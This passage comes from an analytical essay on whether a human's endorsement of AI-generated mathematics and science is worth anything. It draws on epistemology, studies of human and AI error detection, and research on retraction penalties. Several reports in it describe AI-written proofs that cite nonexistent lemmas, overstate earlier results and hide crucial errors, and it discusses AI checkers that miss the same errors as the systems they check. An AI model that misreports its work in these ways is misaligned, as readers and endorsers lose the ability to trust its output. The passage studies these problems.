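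Lackey also gives the example of an eavesdropper. One office worker tells another about their boss's affair, while a third secretly listens at the door. The speaker has not given the eavesdropper any assurance or invited their trust. But if the speaker is reliable, the eavesdropper seems to have just as good a reason to believe the story as the person who was told. Lackey concludes that defenders of assurance face a dilemma. The personal relationship between speaker and listener may be real, but it does not support the belief, and whatever does support the belief, such as the speaker's reliability, does not depend on the relationship.

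Defenders can answer that the eavesdropper does lack something, the right to blame the speaker if the story is false. That seems true, but that right isn't evidence of an affair.

An endorser who cannot check a proof is close to Lackey's unreliable speaker. The endorser may be sincere in taking responsibility, as OpenAI did in its August statement. But a blind endorsement only gives readers someone to blame if the theorem fails. It doesn't make them more confident in the theorem or give them a better reason to build on it.

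Moran's own account does not really help this endorser. He accepts that an assurance gives a reason only under the right conditions, which include the speaker's knowledge, reliability and trustworthiness. A person who cannot tell whether a proof is right does not meet them, however willing they are to answer for it. A blind endorsement therefore fails on the stake account, because no private information backs the signature, and on the assurance account, because the endorser has no authority to give the assurance.

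The endorser could still give an assurance about something they know. Padhi can tell readers that a script compared seven exact values and all of them agreed. Someone who has used a system for a year can say how often it was right. Readers have to notice that these assurances are much narrower than "this theorem is true".

### Whether authors must believe their conclusions

Both accounts assume that people who sign a paper are saying that its conclusion is true. Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright deny this in *Scientific Conclusions Need Not Be Accurate, Justified, or Believed by Their Authors* (2021). Philosophers have proposed rules for ordinary assertion, such as that people should assert only what is true, or only what they have good reason to believe. Dang and Bright argue that none of these rules should govern the main conclusions of scientific papers.

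They use the early work of the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued before 1912 that X-rays were streams of particles, to show that successful science has broken these rules. They also argue that a scientific community learns more if its members explore different hypotheses and publish what can be said for each. If scientists published only conclusions they believed on all the evidence available to them, they would mostly publish what everyone already believed.

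Among the experts who wanted to look well informed, those who read the evidence as pointing against a widely believed conjecture still gave it a 79 per cent chance of being true. Under a rule that authors must believe their conclusions, they could not publish "the conjecture is false". Suppose three such experts publish it anyway, each relying on an independent reading that is right 70 per cent of the time. Someone who sees all three papers should multiply the original odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the conjecture by 3/7 three times, which leaves a 41 per cent chance that it is true. Together, the papers give the community good reason to doubt the conjecture, even though each expert thought their own conclusion was probably wrong.

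If Dang and Bright are right, readers should not expect a signature to show that the signer believes the claim, and a scientist whose conclusion turns out to be false has not necessarily done anything wrong. Punishing every false conclusion would then do harm by discouraging papers that explore unpopular hypotheses. The stake account requires readers to distinguish honest false conclusions from careless ones, but the small model does not, because every exposed error carries the same loss L.

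However, the argument works in the example only because each expert reported a real reading of the evidence. Three authors who made up their readings, or who all relied on the same AI system, would have moved the community to 41 per cent for no good reason. So even if authors don't need to believe their conclusions, readers still depend on them to describe truthfully what they did and found. The argument is also better suited to specialists, who know that a paper is one contribution among many, than to a doctor who reads a single paper and takes its conclusion as advice.

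The idea that researchers can publish claims they do not believe, as one reading among several, seems hardest to apply to proofs. A proof with a gap may add nothing to the evidence for its theorem. Mathematicians can already publish what they only suspect as a conjecture, and OpenAI's warning about its unformalised results served a similar purpose for proofs that might not hold.

### Somebody who can correct the record

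A named endorser can also be useful after publication. When readers find a gap, they need somebody who can say whether it is serious, supply a missing step, or withdraw the paper. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *刚刚，OpenAI撤回了三篇AI数学论文，竟是因为符号写错了* (2026) that the update withdrawing OpenAI's three manuscripts also revised 14 others and changed the citations in 13 more. Mathematicians could already download all 30 the day before, and they needed somebody with authority over the repository to make the changes official.

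A blind endorser fills this role worst when answering questions, because someone who does not understand the proof can only pass them on, perhaps to the system that wrote the proof. Gowers expects language models to become very good at answering such questions, in which case readers could ask the model themselves. But a model's defence of a wrong step may be as fluent as its defence of a right one, and the endorser would be no better able than the reader to notice the error.

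Correcting the record takes less expertise than finding an error. An endorser who could not have found the error may still recognise that several specialists agree about it, and withdraw the claim. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* recommends keeping AI-generated results in repositories that no AI company controls and that record every later change, preferably with room for comments on each paper. Such a repository could preserve objections even if the endorser ignored them, though readers would then have to judge for themselves whether the objections were sound.

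Withdrawing endorsements of claims found to be wrong can help later readers even when the original signature gave the first readers no information. Suppose that an endorser signs 100 claims without checking them and 80 are right. At the exposure rate of 0.3 from the worked example, six of the 20 wrong claims are eventually exposed. If the endorser withdraws those six, 94 remain, and a later reader should give each an 85 per cent chance of being right instead of 80. If nobody updates the record, the six remain endorsed, and readers who have not heard about the errors will continue to rely on them.

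## Whether endorsers can find errors in AI-generated work

The worked example used a detection rate of 0.9 for a good checker and 0.2 for a poor one. Real rates depend heavily on the kind of error. Anyone can check whether a reference exists. Finding a false lemma in a long proof may take a specialist a day, and specialists may never agree on whether a study asked the right question.

Human reviewers missed many errors before AI wrote any papers. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and Payan, 2025) cites controlled experiments in which experts overlooked major errors. In a 2008 study by Sara Schroter and colleagues, reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* found on average about three of the nine major errors planted in each paper, a detection rate of about a third. In the worked example, no stake makes checking worthwhile if the detection rate is below 0.375. Authors have more time and more to lose than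 unpaid reviewers, so they may do better.

### References and numbers

AI systems still get references wrong, although these are the easiest errors to check. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. About thirty specialists refereed the 39 resulting proofs. In at least 12 proofs, they found a citation that was wrong, did not support the claim, or referred to nothing.

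Checking that the references exist exposes only the invented ones. It does not show whether a real paper contains the theorem a proof takes from it, or whether the proof should have cited something else. Some solutions to a problem about Möbius bands closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, and even used its labels, without citing it. One referee called the omission "pretty shocking". An endorser who had never read Schwartz's paper would have had no reason to suspect that a citation was missing.

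Software can help endorsers check whether a paper's claims already appear in earlier work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a test of a search tool for this task. The tool found every exact copy, nearly all paraphrases and about three-quarters of the results that were spread across several papers, with no false alarms.

Software can also redo calculations. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 357 errors planted in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The best reviewers caught 91 per cent of the numerical errors, and in astrophysics they did so by writing and running short programs. They caught between 57 and 73 per cent of the subtlest errors of all types. But two reviewers built on freely available models caught less than 3 per cent of the errors overall.

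### Missing information and badly chosen questions

Omissions are harder to notice than mistakes in the text. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether several AI systems could find them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Seven errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

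AI reviewers sometimes criticise a study's design. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One AI reviewer pointed out that a paper's comparison was trivial, because adding COVID deaths to a total was bound to increase it.

But a detection rate requires agreement on what counts as an error, and there may be no such agreement about questions of design. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, separates checks that a paper is what it claims to be from judgements of its scientific value. AI systems are well suited to the checks, such as looking for fake citations or missing materials. To judge scientific value, they rely on signs such as whether a result survives small changes in the analysis. Hullman points out that a result that survives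 may be genuine, or may reflect a flaw in the data that every version of the analysis shares. Experts also often disagree about which analyses are reasonable, and when many teams analysed the same data on whether darker-skinned football players receive more red cards, their conclusions varied widely.

Invented data may leave no trace in a paper, so even a careful reader might have missed the postdoc's fraud that Machery describes.

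### A wrong step in a long proof

First Proof also provides the best evidence on errors in AI-written proofs. For its first round, in February 2026, the organisers posted ten unpublished problems and gave everyone a week to solve them. OpenAI released attempts at all ten. The company has research mathematicians on its staff, but it missed an error in its proof of the second problem. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it initially thought the proof was probably correct, and changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis.

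The organisers also found the results hard to check. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the mathematicians who run the project, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the round had taught them how difficult checking can be. He said the reaction to some errors was, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" According to the same article, the models may exaggerate what an earlier paper proved or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Daniel Litt, a mathematician outside the project, called the models "not very honest". Moskowitz's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

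For the second round, in June, the organisers recruited the thirty specialists and assigned two or three to each proof. The referees repeatedly noticed that the proofs covered routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hardest ones, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". When a person writes out the easy steps carefully, a reader can reasonably guess that the author understood the hard ones, but can't safely guess the same from these proofs.

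In one failed proof, an AI system tried to establish when a weighted sum of random yes-or-no variables is likely to reach its average. The proof depended on two lemmas that the system attributed to published papers. Neither seemed to be in those papers, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one. An endorser could have found the citation problem by reading the sources, but would have needed to know the subject to tell whether a lemma was false or only wrongly cited.

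All three referees rejected that proof, so specialists can find such errors. The study does not give their detection rate, because nobody knows which errors they missed. They also worked under better conditions than most endorsers, because the organisers already had a correct solution to each problem. Comparing a proof with that solution would show, for example, that one AI system had tried to prove the opposite of the right answer. Somebody endorsing a new theorem has no solution to compare it with.

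### The time it takes

The thirty second-round referees met for two days, so they could spend at most about a day and a half of expert time on each of the 39 proofs, none of them longer than 12 pages. An endorser who gave fifty such proofs the same attention would need about 77 working days. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the four systems, produced its ten solutions for $117.

By the third round, in October, proofs had become cheaper to produce and the results had improved. *First Proof* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems for $36. The best entrant, ProofCouncil, a program that calls the same model many times and checks its work, solved nine for $1,888. Checking the answers still took thirty reviewers two days. The organisers had begun deducting points for wrong answers, while a blank answer scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this makes the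 burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation. It also gives an AI system's developers something like a stake, because a wrong answer lowers their system's score.

Most scientists who use AI spend far less time checking than these referees did. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Achim cites the survey's finding that 46 per cent of the scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking AI output. A quarter of the average saving is about an hour and three-quarters a week.

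In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise, which is sensible because it concentrates effort where errors are harder to see. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that about 45 per cent of the 251 scientists who also answered a survey said that the time they spent checking or correcting answers limits the value of AI.

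These figures cannot show whether scientists rely on AI too much. Someone who sends no follow-up message may have accepted the answer unread or tested it in the laboratory. The hours scientists spend checking also don't show how many errors they find.

### Checking with other AI systems

An endorser who lacks the time or expertise to find errors can ask another AI system to look for them. Ma considers automated checkers too weak to filter out bad papers and doubts that better AI will be enough. Ma argues that a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers, while even a better checker has to work through each paper separately, and that careless authors can keep using worse systems.

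That last objection is getting weaker. SPOT, a 2025 benchmark, collects papers with errors that led to a correction or retraction. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested AI on the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. The best system in the original SPOT study had found 21 per cent of such errors. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the 29, and Google's tool, PAT, found 26.

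PAT divides a paper into segments, spends more computing time on the difficult ones, and has separate AI reviewers examine each. Another AI system then combines their reports and uses web searches to remove invented objections. The original SPOT study used a stricter grader, so part of the improvement over its 21 per cent comes from more lenient grading. Some of the retractions may also have been in the newer models' training data. These problems affect the comparison between PAT and the single call much less, since both used the same model and grader.

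Humans made the errors in SPOT. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tested AI checkers on proofs from First Proof's second round. They kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and 3 correct, with 24 errors in total. In their method, a language model rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks each module separately. This prevents a proof from using a stronger version of a claim than the one it established.

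They also collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. A smaller model missed about 40 per cent of the known errors in these papers after eight attempts, with or without the modules.

| Errors | AI checker | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| 29 errors in human-written mathematics and computer science papers (Jayaram and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one call | 55% |
| The same 29 errors | PAT | 90% |
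| 24 errors in AI-written proofs (Barkallah and colleagues) | GPT-5.5, reading the whole proof | 54% |
| The same 24 errors | GPT-5.5, checking module by module | 66% |
| 109 errors in human-written mathematics papers (Barkallah and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | about 60% |
| 100 planted errors in psychology papers (Litvak) | best single system | 71% |

The detection rates differ partly because the tools and the errors differ, so the table does not establish that AI-written errors are harder to find. A detection rate of 0.54 would still be useful. If a system is right 70 per cent of the time, as GPT-6 Astra was in October, and an endorser signs only proofs that pass a check with that detection rate, a reader could be about 84 per cent confident in a signed proof. This assumes that each wrong proof contains one error. A proof with several errors is easier to catch, because the endorser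 needs to find only one of them.

Authors also miss errors that AI checkers find. Google offered PAT, an AI checker, to authors who were about to submit papers under their own names to two computer science conferences, STOC (theory) and ICML (machine learning). Among those who answered a survey afterwards, 12 per cent at STOC and 35 per cent at ICML said PAT had found significant errors in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix. The survey drew only 857 responses for more than 4,700 reviewed submissions, and authors whose papers turned out to contain errors may have been more likely to reply.

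*To Err Is Human* (2025) provides similar evidence from published AI papers. An AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 of them. Human researchers confirmed 263, more than four per paper, and considered 86 of those substantive. The checker found only 60 per cent of 90 mistakes the researchers had planted, so it probably missed some in the published papers too.

### False alarms

In the small model, a check never rejects a right claim, but AI checkers often object to correct work. Only 56 per cent of the STOC respondents said that PAT's feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Good models do tend to score flawed proofs worse than sound ones. In *SnapJudge* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave a flawed proof a worse score than a sound one 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but it could still misjudge many individual proofs.

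Suppose a tool flags 70 per cent of wrong proofs and half of right ones. If 80 of 100 proofs are right, it flags 40 of those and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. A flagged proof still has a 74 per cent chance of being right, and the endorser in the worked example will sign any proof whose chance is above two-thirds. An endorser who cannot judge the objections will therefore sign flagged and unflagged proofs alike, and readers will learn nothing from the signature. They would learn more from the tool's verdict, since an unflagged proof has an 87 per cent chance of being right.

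An endorser who can judge the objections is in a much better position, because confirming an error is usually easier than finding it. In one SPOT paper, PAT constructed a counterexample to a claim that the single call had accepted, and a specialist could check the counterexample without having to think of it. One author in the conference trials described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". For such endorsers, AI both raises the detection rate and reduces the work of checking. It helps much less when people could not have followed the proof.

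### When checkers share blind spots

Several AI checkers should find more errors than one checker, but only if they miss different errors. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of many language models and found that, on one set of benchmark results, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. Models choosing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

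*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that amounted to about two independent votes after researchers accounted for shared errors. If an endorser relied on judges that each caught half of all errors, nine independent judges would all miss about one error in 500, while two would both miss one in four.

The problem is worst when the checker resembles the system that wrote the proof. Suppose a system drafts 80 right proofs and 20 wrong ones, then checks its own work and discards 14 of the wrong ones. Each remaining proof has a 93 per cent chance of being right. If an unrelated checker then catches 70 per cent of the six remaining wrong proofs, that chance rises to about 98 per cent. But a closely related checker may catch only a tenth of them, because they contain the errors that such systems tend to miss, and the chance then rises by less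 than one point. An endorser's report that a second AI system found no errors is therefore much stronger evidence when the two systems are unrelated.

Barkallah and colleagues found that asking GPT-5.5 to read a whole proof repeatedly hardly increased the share of the First Proof errors it caught. Breaking the proof into modules helped, even with the same model, so changing the method of checking can partly make up for not having a different checker.

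Using different systems helped more in Litvak's experiment. The best system found 71 errors alone, and all of them together found 93, so they missed partly different errors. However, Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also accumulate when systems are combined. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises ten objections each time it reads a paper and has a one-in-ten chance of including the critical one. Running it ten times would leave someone with about a hundred objections to sort through.

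### If readers can run the same tool

A reader with access to the endorser's tool can get the same verdict without the endorser's signature. A tool as good as the careful endorser in the worked example would leave the reader about 98 per cent confident, whoever ran it. If both the reader and the endorser run it, the second run adds almost no information.

The endorser can still contribute knowledge the tool lacks. An endorser who independently catches a fifth of the errors the tool misses raises the reader's confidence by another half a point, which is a small gain for one theorem. The endorser's judgement is worth more when the tool raises many false alarms, because a reader outside the field will not know which ones to dismiss.

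Endorsers can also save readers work. Ma observes that an author organises an argument once, while everyone who wants to verify it must reconstruct it. If an endorser runs the tool, answers its objections, repairs the proof and publishes the record, readers need not repeat that work. But they depend on the endorser to report the results honestly, including any objections that nobody could answer. A reputational stake can encourage honest reporting, since other people can rerun the tool and expose a false report even if they cannot follow the proof.

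### Errors nobody has found

Studies of error detection measure detection rates against a list of known errors. SPOT and the collection of corrected mathematics papers use real errors, but only ones that somebody eventually noticed. The First Proof list contains only errors that the referees saw. Errors too subtle for any specialist to notice are missing from all these lists, so the measured detection rates are too high.

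Planting errors avoids this problem. Litvak knew that every system had missed seven errors only because Litvak had planted them. But nobody knows whether planted errors resemble the ones that scientists and AI systems make. An error inserted into a finished paper may clash with the text around it. When an AI system makes a mistake early in a proof, it can build the rest of the argument around it, so that nothing looks out of place.

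Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many errors two referees have both missed. Suppose two referees each find twelve errors in a long manuscript, and eight are the same. Each has found two-thirds of the other's errors. If they work independently and all errors are equally easy to see, each has probably found two-thirds of the total, which would be 18. Together they have found 16, so about two remain. This estimate is too low if the referees share blind spots; if neither ever notices omissions, for example, it leaves them out.

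Mathematicians could learn more about whether experts can find errors by having them referee AI-written prose proofs before anyone formalises them. Formalisation would later expose some of the gaps the experts missed. OpenAI's October release would provide plenty of material. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42 per cent of the results had complete Lean proofs, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The remaining proofs would be harder to interpret, because a proof that nobody has managed to formalise may be wrong or may use mathematics that Lean's library does not yet contain.

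## Whether wrong endorsements are exposed and punished

An endorser who misses an error suffers for it only once someone else finds the error and colleagues hold it against the endorser. In the small model, the deterrent is the exposure rate q multiplied by the loss L, so a field where errors rarely surface could in principle compensate with harsher penalties.

Suppose q falls from 0.3 to 0.05 while L stays at 10. The expected loss from signing a wrong claim drops from 3 to 0.5, which is less than the benefit of 1. Endorsers will now sign for an AI system that is right only 60 per cent of the time, because signing without checking is worth 0.8 instead of −0.2. They would even gain by signing a claim they knew to be wrong. Raising L above 50 would deter them from signing blindly for this system, and raising it to 60 would restore the original incentives.

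Penalties that are too harsh deter even careful endorsers. If L is 100 and q is 0.3, an endorser who catches nine out of ten errors won't endorse any claims.

| Exposure rate (q) | Loss (L) | Value of signing blind for a 60% system | Value of careful checking (80% source) | What the careful endorser does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | −0.20 | 0.46 | checks |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.51 | signs blind, which is worth 0.90 |
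| 0.05 | 60 | −0.20 | 0.46 | checks |
| 0.3 | 100 | −11.00 | −0.08 | signs nothing |
| 0.5 | 60 | −11.00 | −0.08 | signs nothing |

Comparing the third row with the last shows what might happen if a field settles on severe penalties because errors are rarely exposed, and then acquires AI checkers that expose half of them. If the penalties stay the same, the careful scientists stop signing. This could happen quickly, because anyone can run a new checker over old papers.

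### How many errors come to light

Retractions are the easiest form of exposure to count. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, found about 14 retractions per 100,000 papers in biology and medicine, using records from 2000 onwards. At that rate, journals retracted about 1.4 per cent of seriously wrong papers if one paper in a hundred was seriously wrong, and about 0.14 per cent if one in ten was.

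The rate was already rising then, and a scientist may lose standing without a retraction, after a failed replication or through talk among specialists at a conference. The true exposure rate is therefore higher than these figures, though nobody knows by how much. The 0.3 in the worked example still seems too high for most of science.

Fabricated references give a better test, because an auditor can find them without judging the science. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University searched 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers for references to works that don't exist. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team's software compared each reference with the database record it was supposed to match, then searched four databases for those that didn't match. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The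 share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to about one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

More than 98 per cent of the papers found to contain fabricated references had received no correction, retraction or other action from publishers by February, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Anyone with a search engine can confirm this kind of error, so the lack of action is a bad sign for errors that take a specialist a week to find.

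This is partly because many of these papers were only months old, so publishers may yet act on more of them. Even if they do, the delay weakens the threat. An endorser who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year will treat a loss of 10 in ten years as a loss of about 6 today.

The output of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers, is growing faster than the measures against it, according to a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* summarised in Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers*.

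In mathematics, by contrast, errors may be becoming easier to expose. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error within a day of releasing them, and anyone who tries to formalise a false theorem will eventually get stuck. But formalisation exposes an error only if someone attempts it, and most theorems attract few readers.

### What exposure costs in citations

To estimate the loss, Lu and colleagues took 667 retracted papers by authors who had no other retraction, and tracked citations to the roughly 45,000 papers those authors had already published. None of the earlier papers had been officially faulted. The researchers compared each one with two papers from the same field and year, chosen because their citations had followed nearly the same path until the retraction.

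After a retraction, citations to the authors' earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9 per cent a year if someone else had reported the problem. The loss grew from 4.7 per cent in the first two years to 12.5 per cent after five or more. In about 22 per cent of retractions, the authors had reported the problem themselves, and their earlier papers had no detectable loss of citations.

The average author had about 26 earlier papers, so a loss of a few per cent adds up. Five years on, those papers together were losing about 5.4 citations a year, on top of the 2.9 a year that the retracted paper had lost. An exposed author therefore loses between two and three times as many citations as the paper had been bringing in. If citations were all that mattered, L would be at most 3, and at an exposure rate of 0.3 a scientist would gain by signing a paper they knew was wrong. Any real deterrent must come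 mainly from the loss of jobs, grants and collaborators.

In 2017, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger found a similar drop. Faculty members who had a paper retracted saw citations to their earlier articles fall by about 10 per cent compared with similar scientists who had no retraction. The economists thought readers were revising their opinion of the earlier work, in line with Bayes' theorem.

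They also found that eminent scientists suffered a larger penalty than less distinguished ones when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct, but not when it followed an honest mistake. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* cites a citation penalty of 10 per cent overall and 20 per cent for misconduct. It adds that only a minority of the top-cited authors with many retractions were still top cited in the most recent year.

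The evidence is mixed. *Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations* found no significant fall in citations to scholars accused of scientific misconduct, whether or not journals had retracted the disputed publication. The estimates are negative but too imprecise to rule out either a moderate penalty or none.

### How much one error should cost

In the model, every exposed error counts the same, but a sensible reader would also consider what an error reveals about the endorser. In the worked example, a careful endorser's signed claims are wrong 2.4 per cent of the time and a blind endorser's 20 per cent. A reader who starts out thinking the two kinds of endorser equally likely should, after one exposed error in a signed claim, be about 89 per cent sure that the endorser did not check.

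If the detection rate falls to 0.2, claims signed after a check are wrong about 17 per cent of the time, hardly less often than claims signed blind. The same exposed error should then leave the reader only about 55 per cent sure that the endorser did not check. Where errors are very hard to find, reasonable colleagues will therefore forgive them, and L will be small. This weakens any protection that a stake could give AI-generated proofs, since the penalty shrinks along with the detection rate.

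Colleagues might still blame an endorser for being reckless in signing something the endorser could not check, but they would need to know how the endorser decided to sign.

### Who on the team pays

Most papers have several authors, so readers also have to guess whose fault an error was. Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018) found in *The Reverse Matthew Effect* that a retraction did little harm to citations of eminent co-authors' earlier work. It substantially reduced citations of less eminent co-authors' earlier work, especially if they had worked with someone eminent. The title reverses the sociologists' "Matthew effect", in which famous team members get most of the credit for successes.

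Readers applying Bayes' theorem can, without any malice, blame an unknown author more than an eminent co-author for the same error. Suppose they think an eminent scientist has a 2 per cent chance of being careless and an unknown one a 20 per cent chance, and that a paper contains an error only if at least one of its authors was careless. When an error surfaces in a paper by the two of them, the chance that the unknown author was careless rises to 93 per cent, while the eminent author's rises only to 9 per cent. If both authors were unknown, the figure for each would be 56 per cent, so having an eminent co-author increases the suspicion that falls on the unknown one.

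Joint papers are a problem for the argument from reputation, because the author whose name persuades readers most loses least when the paper fails. Azoulay and colleagues found that eminent scientists lose more after misconduct, but that finding may come from cases in which readers had little doubt about who was responsible.

Careers show the same imbalance. Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, followed 14,579 authors with papers retracted between 1990 and 2015. Of those who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9 per cent had stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. Many others kept publishing after the retraction.

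People leave science for other reasons, so Memon and colleagues matched 2,743 of the authors with similar scientists who had no retraction. The authors with retractions stopped publishing earlier. Those whose retraction came within three years of their first paper were much more likely to leave than more experienced ones. Authors also left more often after retractions for misconduct or plagiarism than after retractions for mistakes. Those who left in the year before the retraction cannot have been reacting to the notice, though some may have been under investigation.

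The more attention a retraction received, the more its authors' departure rate exceeded that of their matches. But about three-quarters of the retracted papers attracted no online attention from six months before the retraction to six months after.

In a second comparison, authors who stayed kept more of their old collaborators over the five years after a retraction than similar scientists did, and also gained more new ones. The old collaborators they kept were less senior and less productive, but the new ones were more highly cited. When the retraction was for an honest mistake, Memon and colleagues found no clear difference in the collaborators' quality.

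*Costly Collaborations* (2014) compared co-authors' output in the five years before and after a retraction. Output fell more after retractions for fraud than after retractions for error, and more abruptly for first authors than for middle authors. First authors are often junior researchers who did most of the work.

L therefore varies widely around its average. A retraction can end a doctoral student's career but do little harm to a professor's, even though the professor usually has more say in whether the paper is submitted.

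### The price of admitting a mistake

How scientists respond after an error surfaces also affects how much reputation they lose. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 American adults to imagine a researcher who had published an interesting result, then rate the researcher's ability and ethics under various scenarios for what happened next.

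When somebody else failed to replicate a result, ratings of the original researcher's ability and ethics fell slightly to moderately, and fell most if the researcher criticised the replication. The ratings rose above their starting level if the researcher agreed that the result might be wrong or ran a new study to find out why the results differed. Researchers who published their own failure to replicate their result gained 0.26 standard deviations for ability and 0.44 for ethics. The largest loss of respect overall was for researchers who simply moved on to another topic, although nobody had shown that they were wrong.

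A sample of 313 psychology researchers gave broadly similar answers, except that they were more forgiving of the colleague who moved on. They also believed that a researcher with exciting but uncertain results was more likely to get and keep a job than one with boring but certain results, even though they thought the second was the better scientist. In the model's terms, they thought the benefit B of an exciting result was greater than any loss from its uncertainty.

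These were judgements about imaginary people, and participants gave up nothing by approving of a stranger's honesty. But they fit Lu and colleagues' finding that self-reported retractions carried no citation penalty, though authors may be more willing to report innocent errors than embarrassing ones. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, also argue that scientists need not worry too much about admitting that they were wrong. If scientists overestimate the damage to their reputations, the threat may influence them more than the actual damage warrants.

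Forgiving endorsers who admit their errors helps the scientific record because it gives them a reason to withdraw wrong claims. It also weakens their incentive to check beforehand. Suppose admitting errors first lets an endorser escape the penalty for half of those that surface. The effective loss falls from 10 to 5, and the endorser in the worked example goes back to endorsing claims without checking them.

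A journal could limit this by asking anyone who withdraws a claim what they did to check it. Ebersole and colleagues' respondents did not judge anyone who had signed a result without understanding it, so they may be less lenient in that case.

### Whether signing makes referees look harder

Medical journals have run randomised trials to test whether referees, who had traditionally been anonymous, write better reviews when they sign them.

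Van Rooyen and colleagues (1999) ran a trial at the *British Medical Journal*, reported in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*. They sent each paper to two reviewers and chose at random which one would be identified to the authors. Two editors and the corresponding author rated the reviews. Identifying reviewers had no important effect on the quality of their reviews, their recommendations or the time they took, but it made them more likely to decline to review.

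A trial at a British psychiatry journal found slightly more support for signing reviews. Signed reviews scored 3.35 on a five-point scale and unsigned ones 3.14, and reviewers who signed reported spending about 24 minutes longer. They were also more polite, and recommended rejection 18 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for reviewers who didn't sign. Signing gives reviewers a reason to be kind as well as careful, because they may later meet the author at a conference.

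Reviewers who refused to take part in the psychiatry trial scored 2.78, which was 0.36 points below the willing reviewers who stayed anonymous. Signing added a smaller 0.21 points. This favours selection over incentive as the explanation for better signed reviews, though reviewers chose whether to take part, and those who did knew they were in a study.

In another trial, researchers put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers, some of whom had to sign their reports. Reviewers noticed about two of the eight on average, and signing made no difference.

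EASE's *Open peer review* (2011) reports that telling *British Medical Journal* reviewers their signed reports might appear on the journal's website did not improve the reports, but may have made them take longer to write and made fewer people willing to write them. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* found a small average improvement in quality across seven randomised trials of open reviewing. *The academic impact of Open Science* covered a wider set of studies and found neutral to positive effects. In one of those studies, of a publisher that let reviewers choose whether to sign, signed reviews were 15 per cent longer than unsigned ones.

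Authors have more at stake than referees, so being named may well affect them more. In most of these trials, only the authors or other referees learned who had written a review, and nobody blamed a referee years later for an error in the published paper. The trials are therefore better evidence about the effect of being identifiable than about the effect of having something to lose if a claim fails.

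Psychologists have studied accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgements to others. In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research and concluded that accountability improves thinking only in special circumstances. People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy, entitled to ask for their reasons, and more concerned with how they reached a judgement than with how it turned out.

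Scientific publishing meets some of these conditions, since readers are often well informed and care about accuracy. But authors often know what their field would like to hear, and people who know their audience's views tend to move towards them, much as Ottaviani and Sørensen's experts do. People who have announced a result also tend to defend it instead of re-examining it. And whether a claim is retracted usually depends on how it turned out, however careful its author was.

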